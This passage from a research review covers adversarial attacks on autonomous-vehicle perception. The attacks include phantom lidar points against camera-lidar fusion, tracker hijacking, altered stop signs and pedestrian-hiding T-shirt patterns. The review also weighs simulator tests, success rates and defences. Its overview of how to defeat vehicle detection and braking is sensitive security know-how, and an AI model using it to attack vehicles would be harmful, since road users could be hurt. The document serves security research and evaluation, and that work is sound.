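Cao and colleagues physically tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where camera and lidar both missed a small altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs nearly 6 metres to stop, so the miniature test doesn't show whether the attack works at distances where detection could still prevent a collision. They also inserted the cone digitally into recorded road scenes at 5 to 35 metres, where the attack succeeded over 95% of the time. They suggest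 that adding radar, or more sensors at different positions, might make the attack harder. An AEB system with its own radar might also have stopped the simulated car.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that an attacker may be able to defeat fusion without tampering with the camera. They studied false lidar points, which can make a detector report an object that isn't there. When the points appeared where the camera image showed no object, fusion worked as intended, and for some algorithms the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. When the points lay in line with a real car, the image of that car was consistent with the false position, because an image shows a car's direction but does not directly measure its distance.

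In over 75 million simulated attacks on recorded data, this version of the attack affected all seven detection algorithms tested, four of which combined camera and lidar. For most of the algorithms, an attacker could use nearly every real car between 15 and 60 metres away to create a phantom. This figure counts a car if at least one of the many settings tried worked, so it measures how often the weakness exists rather than how often a single attempt would succeed.

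Hallyburton and colleagues partly tested the effect on driving behaviour. They recorded sensor data in a simulator, added the false points, ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed its commands. The car braked hard and stopped in its lane with no real obstacle ahead. Until it braked, the commands matched those of the original drive, which is reasonable evidence that the phantom object triggered the stop. The test was open-loop, meaning Apollo's commands did not change the recorded sensor data, so it cannot show whether Apollo would have recovered. In the physical experiments, the laser and the target vehicle's lidar were both stationary.

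Five years later, there is still little research on such attacks. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception from 2019 to 2025. Only seven dealt with fused systems, and two of those concerned the car's estimate of its own position, not its detection of objects. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Many papers recommended fusion as a defence against the attack they demonstrated, often without testing whether it worked.

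The survey's own demonstration does little to fill the gap. Khan and colleagues inserted a false pedestrian into matching camera and lidar recordings, and a detector reported it with a confidence of 0.74. They call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as lidar-only. If they used the standard version, the false camera image did not affect the detection. The test also stopped at detection, so it does not show what a car would have done.

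### The sensor that matters most

Ordinary faults can affect a fused system differently depending on which sensor has them. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault into Apollo in a simulator. They ran 100 traffic scenarios with and without each fault to exclude violations that would have happened anyway. Violations included collisions, but also obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

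| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera knocked out of position | 0.6 |
| Overexposed camera | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Noise from a lidar circuit fault | 51.0 |
| Strong light on the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar knocked out of position | 90.6 |
| Lidar tilted | 95.0 |

Apollo coped with many camera faults because the lidar compensated for them, but the camera seldom compensated for lidar faults. A displaced lidar puts every object in the wrong place, and a camera that supplies mainly labels and outlines cannot correct the distances. The number of sensors was therefore a misleading measure of the system's redundancy.

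A search algorithm adjusted each fault to find its most harmful form, and random settings produced fewer violations. The absolute figures therefore do not measure how often a faulty car would break the rules in ordinary traffic, and the ranking is more informative.

Strong light was the clearest common cause, since it overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at once. Tian and colleagues found that violations became much more frequent when it affected both sensors. They also tried to reproduce selected violations with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They succeeded in 60% of cases with a partly covered lens, about 80% with a displaced or tilted lidar, and 92% with strong light on both sensors. Because they had chosen cases that already failed in simulation, these percentages measure how often the simulator's failures carry over to a real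 car, not how often the car fails overall.

Other designs depend on the camera instead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar networks by disturbing one sensor at a time in recorded data. For one object detector, CRN, heavily blurring the front camera's images lowered a standard accuracy score by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%.

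Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the image to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match. This filters out radar phantoms, but it also makes the radar unlikely to recover a pedestrian the camera has missed. In Shimizu and colleagues' simulation, one sensor could make up for the other because the system pooled their separate detections. Two cars with identical hardware could therefore respond very differently to a blinded camera, depending on how they combine the sensors' data. Zhou and colleagues measured only perception, so the effect on braking remains unknown.

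### Checking one sensor against another

Fusion can hide a sensor fault while correcting the error it causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with a dirty camera may drive normally because its lidar detects what the camera misses, and the loss of the camera as a backup may go unnoticed until the lidar also fails.

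The usual remedy is a plausibility check, which looks for reports that contradict each other or the laws of physics. Geissler and colleagues combined three kinds. The first uses a single sensor's data, for instance to test whether a reported object lies outside the sensor's field of view or behind something solid. The second compares sensors that should both detect the object. The third tests the fused result against rules about how objects behave. In simulations of a motorway and a city junction, several typical faults, such as a roadside sensor pointing the wrong way, left recognisable patterns in the check results. No simulated car acted on these results, and the researchers stress that the probability that an object exists does not measure risk, because it leaves out the consequences for road users.

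A check needs an independent source to find missing or invented objects. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) uses a separate map of occupied space, and states that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of the main system's errors. Even a perfect comparison shows only that two sources disagree, not which one is wrong. If the lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera does not, the software must still decide whether to brake, and it again has to choose between acting on any sensor's report and requiring all sensors to agree. If the same cause blinds both sensors, they agree and the check detects no error.

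Hallyburton and colleagues reconstructed and tested a published check for phantom objects, which looks for the "shadow" that a solid object leaves in lidar data because laser light cannot pass through it. The check missed 58% to 91% of the attacks that had succeeded against the four fusion algorithms, and it rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects. A car that relied on it would have avoided some phantoms but missed many real vehicles. The method's inventors had reported much better results, which Hallyburton and colleagues attribute partly to the use of perfect object boxes instead of a detector's output.

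Checks can work better when the false data conflict with something the car can observe. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines cars that share perception data by radio, where a malicious sender can shift the apparent position of another vehicle. In closed-loop simulation, making a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the receiving car's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. A check developed in the paper detected the manipulation in all 22 runs, including attempts to cause false braking. But to prevent a collision, the car would also have to discard the false position and start braking while it still had room to stop.

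## Tests on recorded driving data: errors that tracking makes worse

Trackers predict an object's motion so that they can keep following it when the detector briefly misses it, but these predictions can also make a brief error last longer. Researchers have studied this mainly by running detectors and trackers on recorded video, changing a few frames and comparing the resulting tracks with the originals. These tests are open-loop, meaning that the tracker's output does not affect how the car drives, so they do not show whether a lost track would cause a collision.

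### Moving a detection instead of hiding it

Jia and colleagues argued that hiding an object must succeed in over 98% of frames to affect tracking. They also tested an attack that avoids this requirement, which they called tracker hijacking. For a few frames, it makes the detector report the target vehicle slightly to one side instead of at its true position.

The researchers chose 20 clips by hand from a random sample of 100 in Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of videos filmed from cars. In ten clips, they tried to move a parked vehicle's track into the ego vehicle's path. In the other ten, they tried to move the track of a vehicle driving ahead off the road. They counted an attack as successful if, after it stopped, the tracker could no longer match the vehicle's correct box to any existing track.

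On average, attacking two or three consecutive frames, about a tenth of a second of video, was enough. Attacking three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while hiding the vehicle for less than the full retention limit succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Hiding occasionally worked because a change of heading during the gap could make the vehicle reappear away from its predicted position. The attack needed fewer frames for parked vehicles than for moving ones.

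The comparison assumes that both attacks fool the detector in every attacked frame, so it isolates the tracker's response. The rates may not hold for ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose clips that suited their two scenarios.

### Why the error outlasts the attack

When the box jumps sideways, a Kalman filter estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. If the false box is half a metre to the left of the vehicle's true position, a jump to it between two frames, at 30 frames a second, corresponds to 15 metres per second. If the filter is tuned to add a third of this to its velocity estimate, the track moves left at 5 metres per second and crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 0.7 seconds, although the vehicle has not moved sideways.

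When the correct detections return, the tracker compares them with the track's predicted position. If they are still close to it, the tracker matches them and the track recovers. This is why attacking a single frame succeeded only 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the filter's tuning. If they are too far from it, the old track continues on its false course for R frames, and the tracker takes H frames to create a new track for the real vehicle.

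Jia and colleagues found that the values of H and R made little difference to how many frames the attack needed. They make a large difference to how long its effects last:

| Settings at 30 frames/s | False track continues for | Real vehicle waits for a new track |
|---|---|---|
| R = 60, H = 6 (recommended) | 2.0 s | 0.2 s |
| R = 5, H = 2 | 0.17 s | 0.07 s |

Jia and colleagues warned that either version of the attack could cause a crash. But with the recommended settings, the vehicle ahead is missing from its true position for only about 0.3 seconds, including three attacked frames. In Salay and colleagues' scenario, the shortest dangerous interruption of braking was longer, at 0.48 seconds. A false track that enters the lane and stays for two seconds seems more likely to affect the car, by making it brake unnecessarily. The recordings can't show whether either effect would occur, because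 no vehicle was responding to the false tracks.

### From recordings to the road

In *ControlLoc* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues objected that Jia and colleagues had specified the false boxes by hand in their evaluation instead of making a detector produce them. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the earlier patches, the patches succeeded in 20.69% of tests on recorded data and in no outdoor tests. The figure of nearly 100% therefore describes how a tracker responds to a misplaced box and does not measure how often an attacker can misplace one.

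Ma and colleagues then developed a stronger attack. On 40 clips from two public datasets, with four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded in 98.1% of tests and needed 2.8 frames on average. Its lowest success rate was 96.9%, against Apollo's tracker.

For the outdoor test, researchers attached a screen to the back of a car, filmed it from an approaching vehicle and ran Apollo's camera detector and tracker on the videos. The attack succeeded in 79% of the videos, which covered 72 combinations of position, light and background. The rate was 87% on a cloudy day and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare. The paper's 2024 version reported 77.5% for printed patches, based on 40 videos. The 2025 version calls static printed patches insufficient for this kind of attack, so the earlier figure is weak evidence that a printed pattern would work.

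Because these videos were still open-loop, Ma and colleagues estimated the effect on driving by injecting the false motion measured outdoors into Apollo in a simulator. They report two different averages, 84.4% and 77.5%, for the share of runs that ended in a collision or a needless emergency stop. Both averages apply only after a track has been misled. If the 79% outdoor success rate applied independently, between 61% and 67% of attempts would end in a collision or needless emergency stop.

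The outcome also depended on speed. When the false track moved out of the lane, slow cars were safer because the effect could wear off before they reached the vehicle ahead. When it moved into the lane, fast cars were more likely to pass before it was far enough into their path to trigger braking. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they cite research showing that attacks of this general kind have had limited effect on such systems.

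*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022) describes an earlier physical attack that misled trackers following a single chosen object. The attack relied on a projector and dark surroundings, and its relevance to cars is doubtful because driving software tracks many objects at once.

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tracker can fail even when every detection is correct. In the attack, a person or vehicle moves near another in a way that the tracker's motion model predicts badly, and the tracker transfers the first one's identity to the second. The tracker then attributes part of each object's history to the other. It could give a pedestrian walking alongside the road the history of one walking towards it, which would mislead the prediction module.

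In a simulator, this succeeded every time against SORT and up to 93% of the time against five newer trackers. Simplified movements that a person can perform succeeded up to 45% of the time in real-world trials. Defences that look for altered images do not apply, because the camera images are genuine. The success rates measure how often identities were swapped, though, and many swaps would not affect how a car drives. If two pedestrians are walking in the same direction at the same speed, swapping their histories barely changes the prediction for either.

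### Wrong labels

A wrong label can also break a track even when the box is in the right place. Apollo and Autoware both use different tracking settings for different types of object, and both are less likely to match a new detection to a track of a different type.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They combined a camera-lidar detector with separate tracking and prediction programs, then changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the "motorcycle" and, after half a second of wrong labels, discarded the car's original track and its history. The new track contained too little motion for the prediction program to start, so the software stopped predicting the car's path even though the detector had found the car throughout.

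The loss of history resembles what happened in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian. But Zhang and colleagues chose this one example to illustrate a possibility, and they give no success rate. They also note that results depend on how the tracker and predictor work. Apollo, for instance, smooths trajectories before prediction and may not predict the movement of slow objects, so some errors that affect a research system would not affect Apollo's predictions.

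In another demonstration, the researchers shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The software uses this estimate to place the objects it detects, so every surrounding object appeared to shift together. The software then wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

### Late detections

A correct detection that arrives late is also an error, because the scene has since changed. When a car is travelling at 35 mph, a lidar scan that is one second old makes a stationary obstacle ahead appear 15.6 metres too far away, unless the software corrects for the car's movement.

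Sensor fusion can make a delay more damaging if only one sensor is late. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, the fused detections were out of place and the system missed some objects, including a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. This was again a single example, with a detector known to be especially sensitive to late lidar data. Earlier studies of misaligned sensors mostly considered delays of under half a second, but Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that caused delays of more than eight seconds.

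Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, measured smaller delays more systematically. They modified lidar data from nuScenes so that the detectors used by Apollo and Autoware reported more objects, which take longer to process. The average delay grew by up to 11.5 milliseconds, and a car at 35 mph travels only 18 centimetres in that time. Dropped frames were a larger problem, because a system running at ten frames a second drops any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds. The percentage of dropped frames rose by 9%, and the predicted paths of other vehicles deviated significantly as a result.

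A dropped frame has the same effect on the tracker as missing every object in that frame. In Apollo, fusion waits for the lidar result before adding data from other sensors, so the camera cannot fill the gap in time. Such heavy loads seem rare in ordinary driving, since Apollo found more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of the nearly 300,000 lidar frames that Pham and colleagues examined.

False detections can also slow down the tracker, which has to compare every new box with every existing track. With 20 boxes and 20 tracks there are 400 possible pairs, and with 200 of each there are 40,000. *TrackShield* (2026) presents a defence that checks for sudden growth in the number of tracks and limits the matching work. In its tests, attacks designed to cause delay also severely reduced tracking accuracy.

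### Newer trackers

Replacing SORT with a newer tracker may not help much if the detector produces enough false boxes. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) combined two detectors with SORT and three of its successors, then attacked them by altering whole images in video from a driving simulator. They measured performance with HOTA, a score that combines how well a system finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With the older detector, YOLOv3, the four trackers scored between 53% and 56% on unaltered video and between 15% and 17% under attack. With YOLOv4 they scored between 25% and 27% under attack, so the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of tracker.

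Another score fell to −772.6% in the worst case. The score is 1 minus the number of errors per real object, so there were almost nine errors for every real object. Most were small false boxes, and many might never affect a car. In a related test, where one fixed pattern covered every frame, the detectors mostly labelled the false objects as birds or chairs, which software that mainly tracks vehicles would often filter out. The attacker would also need to control the entire camera image, which a patch on another vehicle does not allow.

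Some recent trackers replace the Kalman filter and matching rules with a neural network that carries a learned memory of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested attacks on five of these trackers using MOT17 and MOT20, two standard sets of pedestrian videos. The attacks lowered HOTA by up to about 30 points and increased identity switches more than tenfold. Such trackers can follow only a fixed number of objects at once, so persistent false tracks can crowd out real ones. Like a Kalman filter, a learned memory can also carry errors into later frames. The physical versions of these attacks were only simulated, and tests on pedestrian videos don't show how a car would respond.

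### Defences

Tracking also lets a system check whether objects move plausibly. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) describes two such checks. PercepGuard tests whether an object moves like others of its class. For example, something labelled as a person should not move like a car. 3D-TC2 predicts where objects should appear next and compares the predictions with new lidar detections to find objects an attacker has inserted.

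A track corrupted by an attack can pass these checks if its false motion is plausible. Ma and colleagues' attack evaded PercepGuard in 98.8% of cases, because a car that appears to change lanes still moves like a car. It evaded PhySense, which also examines an object's appearance and its interactions with others, in 89.16% of cases. A third check, VOGUES, raised false alarms in 95% of attack-free cases. Its designers had evaluated it on tracking a single object, so this result shows that it transfers poorly to tracking many objects, not that it fails at its original task.

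A second sensor helped more if the system used it to locate objects. The attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs when Apollo's sensor fusion gave priority to the camera, but the lidar could often correct the false position when it had priority. Most attacks on trackers assume a system that relies on cameras, so their success rates are weak evidence about vehicles that use lidar to locate objects.

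Ma and colleagues suggest stricter rules for keeping tracks that no longer match any detection, such as rules that consider the tracker's confidence. Like a lower retention limit, such rules would remove phantom vehicles sooner but could also delete the track of a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a parked van.

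## Simulated drives towards hidden stop signs and pedestrians

A recording can show that a tracker has lost a stop sign, but finding out whether the car would then have driven past it takes a closed-loop test, which is cheapest and safest to run in a simulator. Two studies by overlapping teams, published in 2022 and 2023, tested the best-known attacks on stop signs this way. Both found that the original attacks almost never made a car run the sign, but the second also found that redesigned versions often did.

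### Three attacks on one simulated car

Shen and colleagues connected driving software to the SVL simulator and tested three attacks that hide stop signs. The inventors of these attacks had tested them only on detectors. Shen and colleagues reproduced two of them, ShapeShifter and the 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues, as images on a simulated sign. They could not reproduce the third, the 2019 SIB attack, so they removed detections at the rates its inventors had reported.

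The simulated car approached a junction at 10 to 30 mph in different light and weather. Its tracker created a track after 4 consecutive detections and deleted it after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds without a detection. The planner began to brake when the distance to a tracked sign fell to the car's stopping distance at a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². If the track disappeared, the car sped up again.

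The attacks were very effective in individual frames. ShapeShifter hid the stop sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph, when the car did not stop at all. The other two attacks never made the car cross the line.

The tracker's long retention limit accounts for most of this. To remove the track before braking begins, an attack must hide the sign for two continuous seconds. At 10 mph the car travels 9 metres in that time and needs another 3 metres to stop, so the attack has to start working about 12 metres from the sign. That distance rises to 30 metres at 20 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter worked best at close range, so it had enough time only against the slowest car.

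Even at 10 mph, the attack succeeded only when the camera was the sole source of information about the sign. The car stopped when its software combined the camera's detections with a map that already contained the sign. A pattern on a sign cannot alter a stored map, but the map does not protect pedestrians or help with signs installed after it was made.

To check how realistic the simulator was, Shen and colleagues also drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence on these drives with its confidence in the simulator. The correlation averaged 0.75, which means that confidence rose and fell at similar points in the approach, though the detector may not have found the sign equally often in both settings.

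Later measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that simulated signs may be easier to detect than real ones, which would make attacks look weaker in simulation than they are. At 15 to 20 metres, the YOLOv2 detector found one altered sign in 99% of frames in a purely simulated test, but it found an unaltered sign in only 31% of frames in outdoor video.

### Outdoor measurements inside a simulator

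Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring detection rates outdoors and using the simulator only for the driving. They printed full-size stop signs with the most effective published attack for each of four detectors, plus a second attack for one of them. They placed the signs beside a road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. Earlier studies had usually moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane does not do.

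The researchers divided the approach to the sign into nine distance bands and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per band. In the simulator, they used the sign's true position as the detector's output and deleted it as often as the detector had missed the sign in that band. The remaining detections went to a Kalman filter tracker and a planner from Apollo. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, typical speeds on roads with stop signs, with ten runs for each combination of attack and speed.

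None of the five attacks caused a violation, which the researchers defined as crossing the stop line. Yet by the usual component-level measure, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues succeeded 71.2% of the time, and all five averaged about 45%.

The detection rates by distance explain the difference. The table shows them for three of the attacks, including one from 2022 known as FTE.

| Distance | YOLOv2, normal sign | YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues' attack | YOLOv3, normal sign | YOLOv3, SIB attack | YOLOv5, normal sign | YOLOv5, FTE attack |
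|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |

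A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop when it brakes hard. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker nearly always had a track in time. The attack was much more effective beyond 20 metres, but at that speed the car did not yet need to brake.

The table also shows that the 71.2% figure is misleading. It averages the miss rate over the nine bands, and in five of them YOLOv2 could not find a normal sign either. The average for the normal sign is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. At 10 to 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. The attacks on YOLOv3 added about nine points and the attack on YOLOv5 added 15. Much of the apparent gap between component-level and system-level success therefore comes from counting misses that would have happened without an attack.

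The finding of no violations may also cover fewer cases than it seems to. The paper's summary gives a violation rate of 0% for normal signs at all three speeds, but its later results include only cases in which the car reliably stopped for a normal sign. They exclude YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, probably because the car would often run a normal sign even without an attack. At 30 mph, the camera takes about seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. If YOLOv2 detects a normal sign in 31.3% of them, the chance of four detections in a row is only about 3%, so the car would usually fail to stop.

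### Attacks redesigned around the critical range

Wang and colleagues argued that the attacks failed because their inventors had treated all distances as equally important. Wang's team redesigned three attacks to focus on the critical range, printed new signs, and repeated the measurements and simulated drives.

| Detector and attack | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
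| YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from 0% to an average of about 70%. In the case that reached only 10%, the researchers had to adjust the attack further to get any violations.

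An attack's component-level success rate over all distances is a poor guide to whether a car will stop. The original attack on YOLOv2 and the redesigned attack on YOLOv3 had similar overall success rates, at 71.2% and 70.4%. But the original never made the car cross the line, while the redesigned attack did so in 40% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 mph. The two attacks differed much more within the critical range, where the original succeeded in 33.1% of frames and the redesigned one in 65.6%.

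The redesigned attacks worked better against faster cars, which is the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found for ShapeShifter. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres but in only about 4% of frames at 10 to 15 metres. A car at 35 mph has to start braking at about 20 metres, before the detector recovers. A car at 25 mph doesn't have to brake until about 10 metres, by which time the tracker has found the sign. The danger of an attack therefore depends on whether it works at the distances where a car at a given speed has to start braking.

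### Gentler braking

The original attacks did cause violations when the researchers changed the car's braking. They tested the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three sets of tracking rules and two deceleration rates: 6 m/s², which they treat as a car's maximum, and 3.4 m/s².

| Tracking rule | Original attack, 6 m/s² | Original attack, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned attack, 6 m/s² | Redesigned attack, 3.4 m/s² |
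|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4, R = 6 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| H = 3, R = 5 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| H = 4, R = 40 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where this attack was much more effective. So the claim that existing attacks cannot make a car run a stop sign holds only if the car brakes hard when it detects the sign late.

It is less clear how many of these violations the attack caused, because Wang and colleagues report no runs with a normal sign and gentle braking. Braking at 3.4 m/s², a car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. YOLOv5 found a normal sign in only 25.3% of frames at 35 to 40 metres and never found it farther away, so the tracker would rarely have a track of the sign by the time the car had to brake. A car that never braked harder would cross the line almost every time, with or without the attack. But the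 car in the simulation stopped in time in half or more of its runs against the original attack, so it must sometimes have braked harder than 3.4 m/s² or found the sign earlier than the outdoor measurements imply.

The differences between the tracking rules are also hard to interpret. With ten runs in each case, the gap between 20% and 50% is only three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

### Pedestrians

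Wang and colleagues then tested an existing attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the person wearing it. They filmed a pedestrian outdoors, digitally added the pattern to the videos and again used the measured detection rates in the simulator. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, for the original pattern and for one redesigned around the critical range.

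| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

The original T-shirt pattern, published in 2020, led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned pattern in about 82%. The 47% figure contradicts the broader claim that attacks designed without regard to tracking and braking do not affect driving, although that claim held for the stop-sign attacks in the main experiment.

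The T-shirt's success is consistent with the tracking rules. At 35 mph, a tracker that needs four detections in a row must get them before the car is about 20 metres away. In the last 5 metres before that point, YOLOv5 missed the pedestrian in 37.4% of frames and the FTE stop sign in 11.8%. If misses are independent, the tracker would fail to form a track in time in about 68% of approaches to the pedestrian and 17% of approaches to the sign. The simulated collision rate was 60% and the violation rate was 0%, which are reasonably close to these estimates for ten runs each.

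However, the paper reports no runs in which the pedestrian wore an ordinary shirt. This matters most for YOLOv2, which could not detect a normal stop sign beyond 20 metres and may have been almost as poor at detecting people at that range. Some of its collisions at 30 and 35 mph might have happened even with an ordinary shirt. YOLOv5 had the longest range of the three, so its results are probably the best guide to the patterns' effect. Its average collision rate was 23% with the original pattern and 80% with the redesigned one. These rates count a light impact and a crash at full speed equally.

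### Limits of the 2023 study

Ten runs are too few to show that an attack never works. An attack that causes a violation in a quarter of approaches would still cause none in ten runs about 6% of the time. The evidence that the redesign worked is much stronger, because the redesigned attacks caused violations in 43 of 60 runs and the original attacks caused none.

The simulation also did not model how misses cluster within each band of distance. Clustering could change the results in either direction, because long runs of misses can delete a track, while long runs of detections make it easier to create one. The researchers had the video frames in order, so replaying the actual sequence of detections and misses would have been a better test.

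Another weakness is the choice of detectors. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 were several years old in 2023. Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, found the normal sign in every frame out to 45 metres, and the SIB attack affected it only beyond 40 metres. The researchers caution that their version of Faster R-CNN may differ from the one the attack was made for. They tested the redesigned attack only on the three faster detectors, because these are better suited to real-time use, so the study doesn't show whether it would work on Faster R-CNN, which had the longest range.

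The simulated car relied on a single camera, with no lidar, radar or map to find what the camera missed. It also had no separate AEB, which could prevent many of the pedestrian collisions or make them less severe. AEB would make little difference at a stop sign, since it brakes for obstacles in the car's path, not for traffic signs. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew exactly which detector the car used. They acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems remained unclear, and members of the group later tested the sign recognition of commercial cars.

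For these reasons, the violation and collision rates are not reliable estimates of what would happen on a public road. The comparison between the original and redesigned attacks is more reliable, because the simulations used the same detectors, tracker and brakes for both.

### Later simulations

Some later studies have used simpler driving software. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tested an altered stop sign in the CARLA simulator. The car drove at 85 km/h (53 mph) and began to brake when the detector's confidence passed a threshold. The paper describes no tracker. The car stopped before a normal sign but about 10 metres past the altered one.

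The two stopping points were 14.6 metres apart, which the car covers in about 0.6 seconds at that speed. The attack therefore delayed braking but did not prevent it. Two changes restored the stop. One adjusted the braking force to the car's speed and the remaining distance, and the other applied full braking as soon as a side camera detected the sign. Both results suggest that spare braking capacity can make up for late detection. However, the speed was far above normal for a road with stop signs, and the main comparison appears to use one run per condition.

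Distance also matters for phantom signs, which are stop signs that the car detects but that do not exist. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reused the settings from Shen and colleagues' platform to count how often a car stopped for them. A new attack outperformed SIB mainly because it worked from farther away, so the car reacted earlier. The long retention limit that protected the car when real signs were hidden is a disadvantage here, because the car keeps a phantom sign for two seconds after the last false detection.

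### A defence tested in closed loop

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trials, which tested a defence against the redesigned attack of Wang and colleagues. The defence uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of the detector, so an attacker cannot know in advance which versions will process the image. A pattern that fools one version often fails to fool another.

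The defence has two modes. The first runs ten versions on every frame. The second runs the ordinary detector and a tracker, and runs the extra versions only when a tracked object disappears abruptly for three frames.

In the outdoor test, a vehicle approached a printed sign from 20 metres. The attack had no effect on the undefended detector until the vehicle was 12 metres away. It succeeded in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 metres and in all frames at 4 to 8 metres. The defence reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.5% in the first mode and 5.8% in the second. The defence was less effective on recordings from a third-party vehicle security challenge, in which the sign appeared smaller. Two versions of the attack succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames in these recordings without the defence, and in 22% to 35% with it.

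Wu and colleagues then ran stop-sign trials in a simulator at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it always stopped before the line. With the attack and no defence, its performance fell quickly as speed increased. At 40 km/h it missed the sign in more than half of the trials, even when the researchers partly matched the pattern's brightness to the surroundings, which weakens the attack. When they matched it fully, the car still missed the sign in over 10% of trials.

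With the defence running, the car never missed the sign at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed no stops in the first mode, but in rare cases it missed one in the second mode because the tracker had too few frames to establish a track before the sign vanished.

The simulated attack seems to have been stronger than the printed one. Outdoors, the undefended detector worked normally between 20 and 12 metres. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 40 km/h takes about 14 frames to cover those 8 metres, which is more than enough for three detections. The car needs only about 10 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so if the simulated detector had performed as it did outdoors, the undefended car should have stopped. The simulated trials are good evidence that the defence helps against an attack that already works at long range, but they do not show that a printed sign would cause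 as many missed stops.

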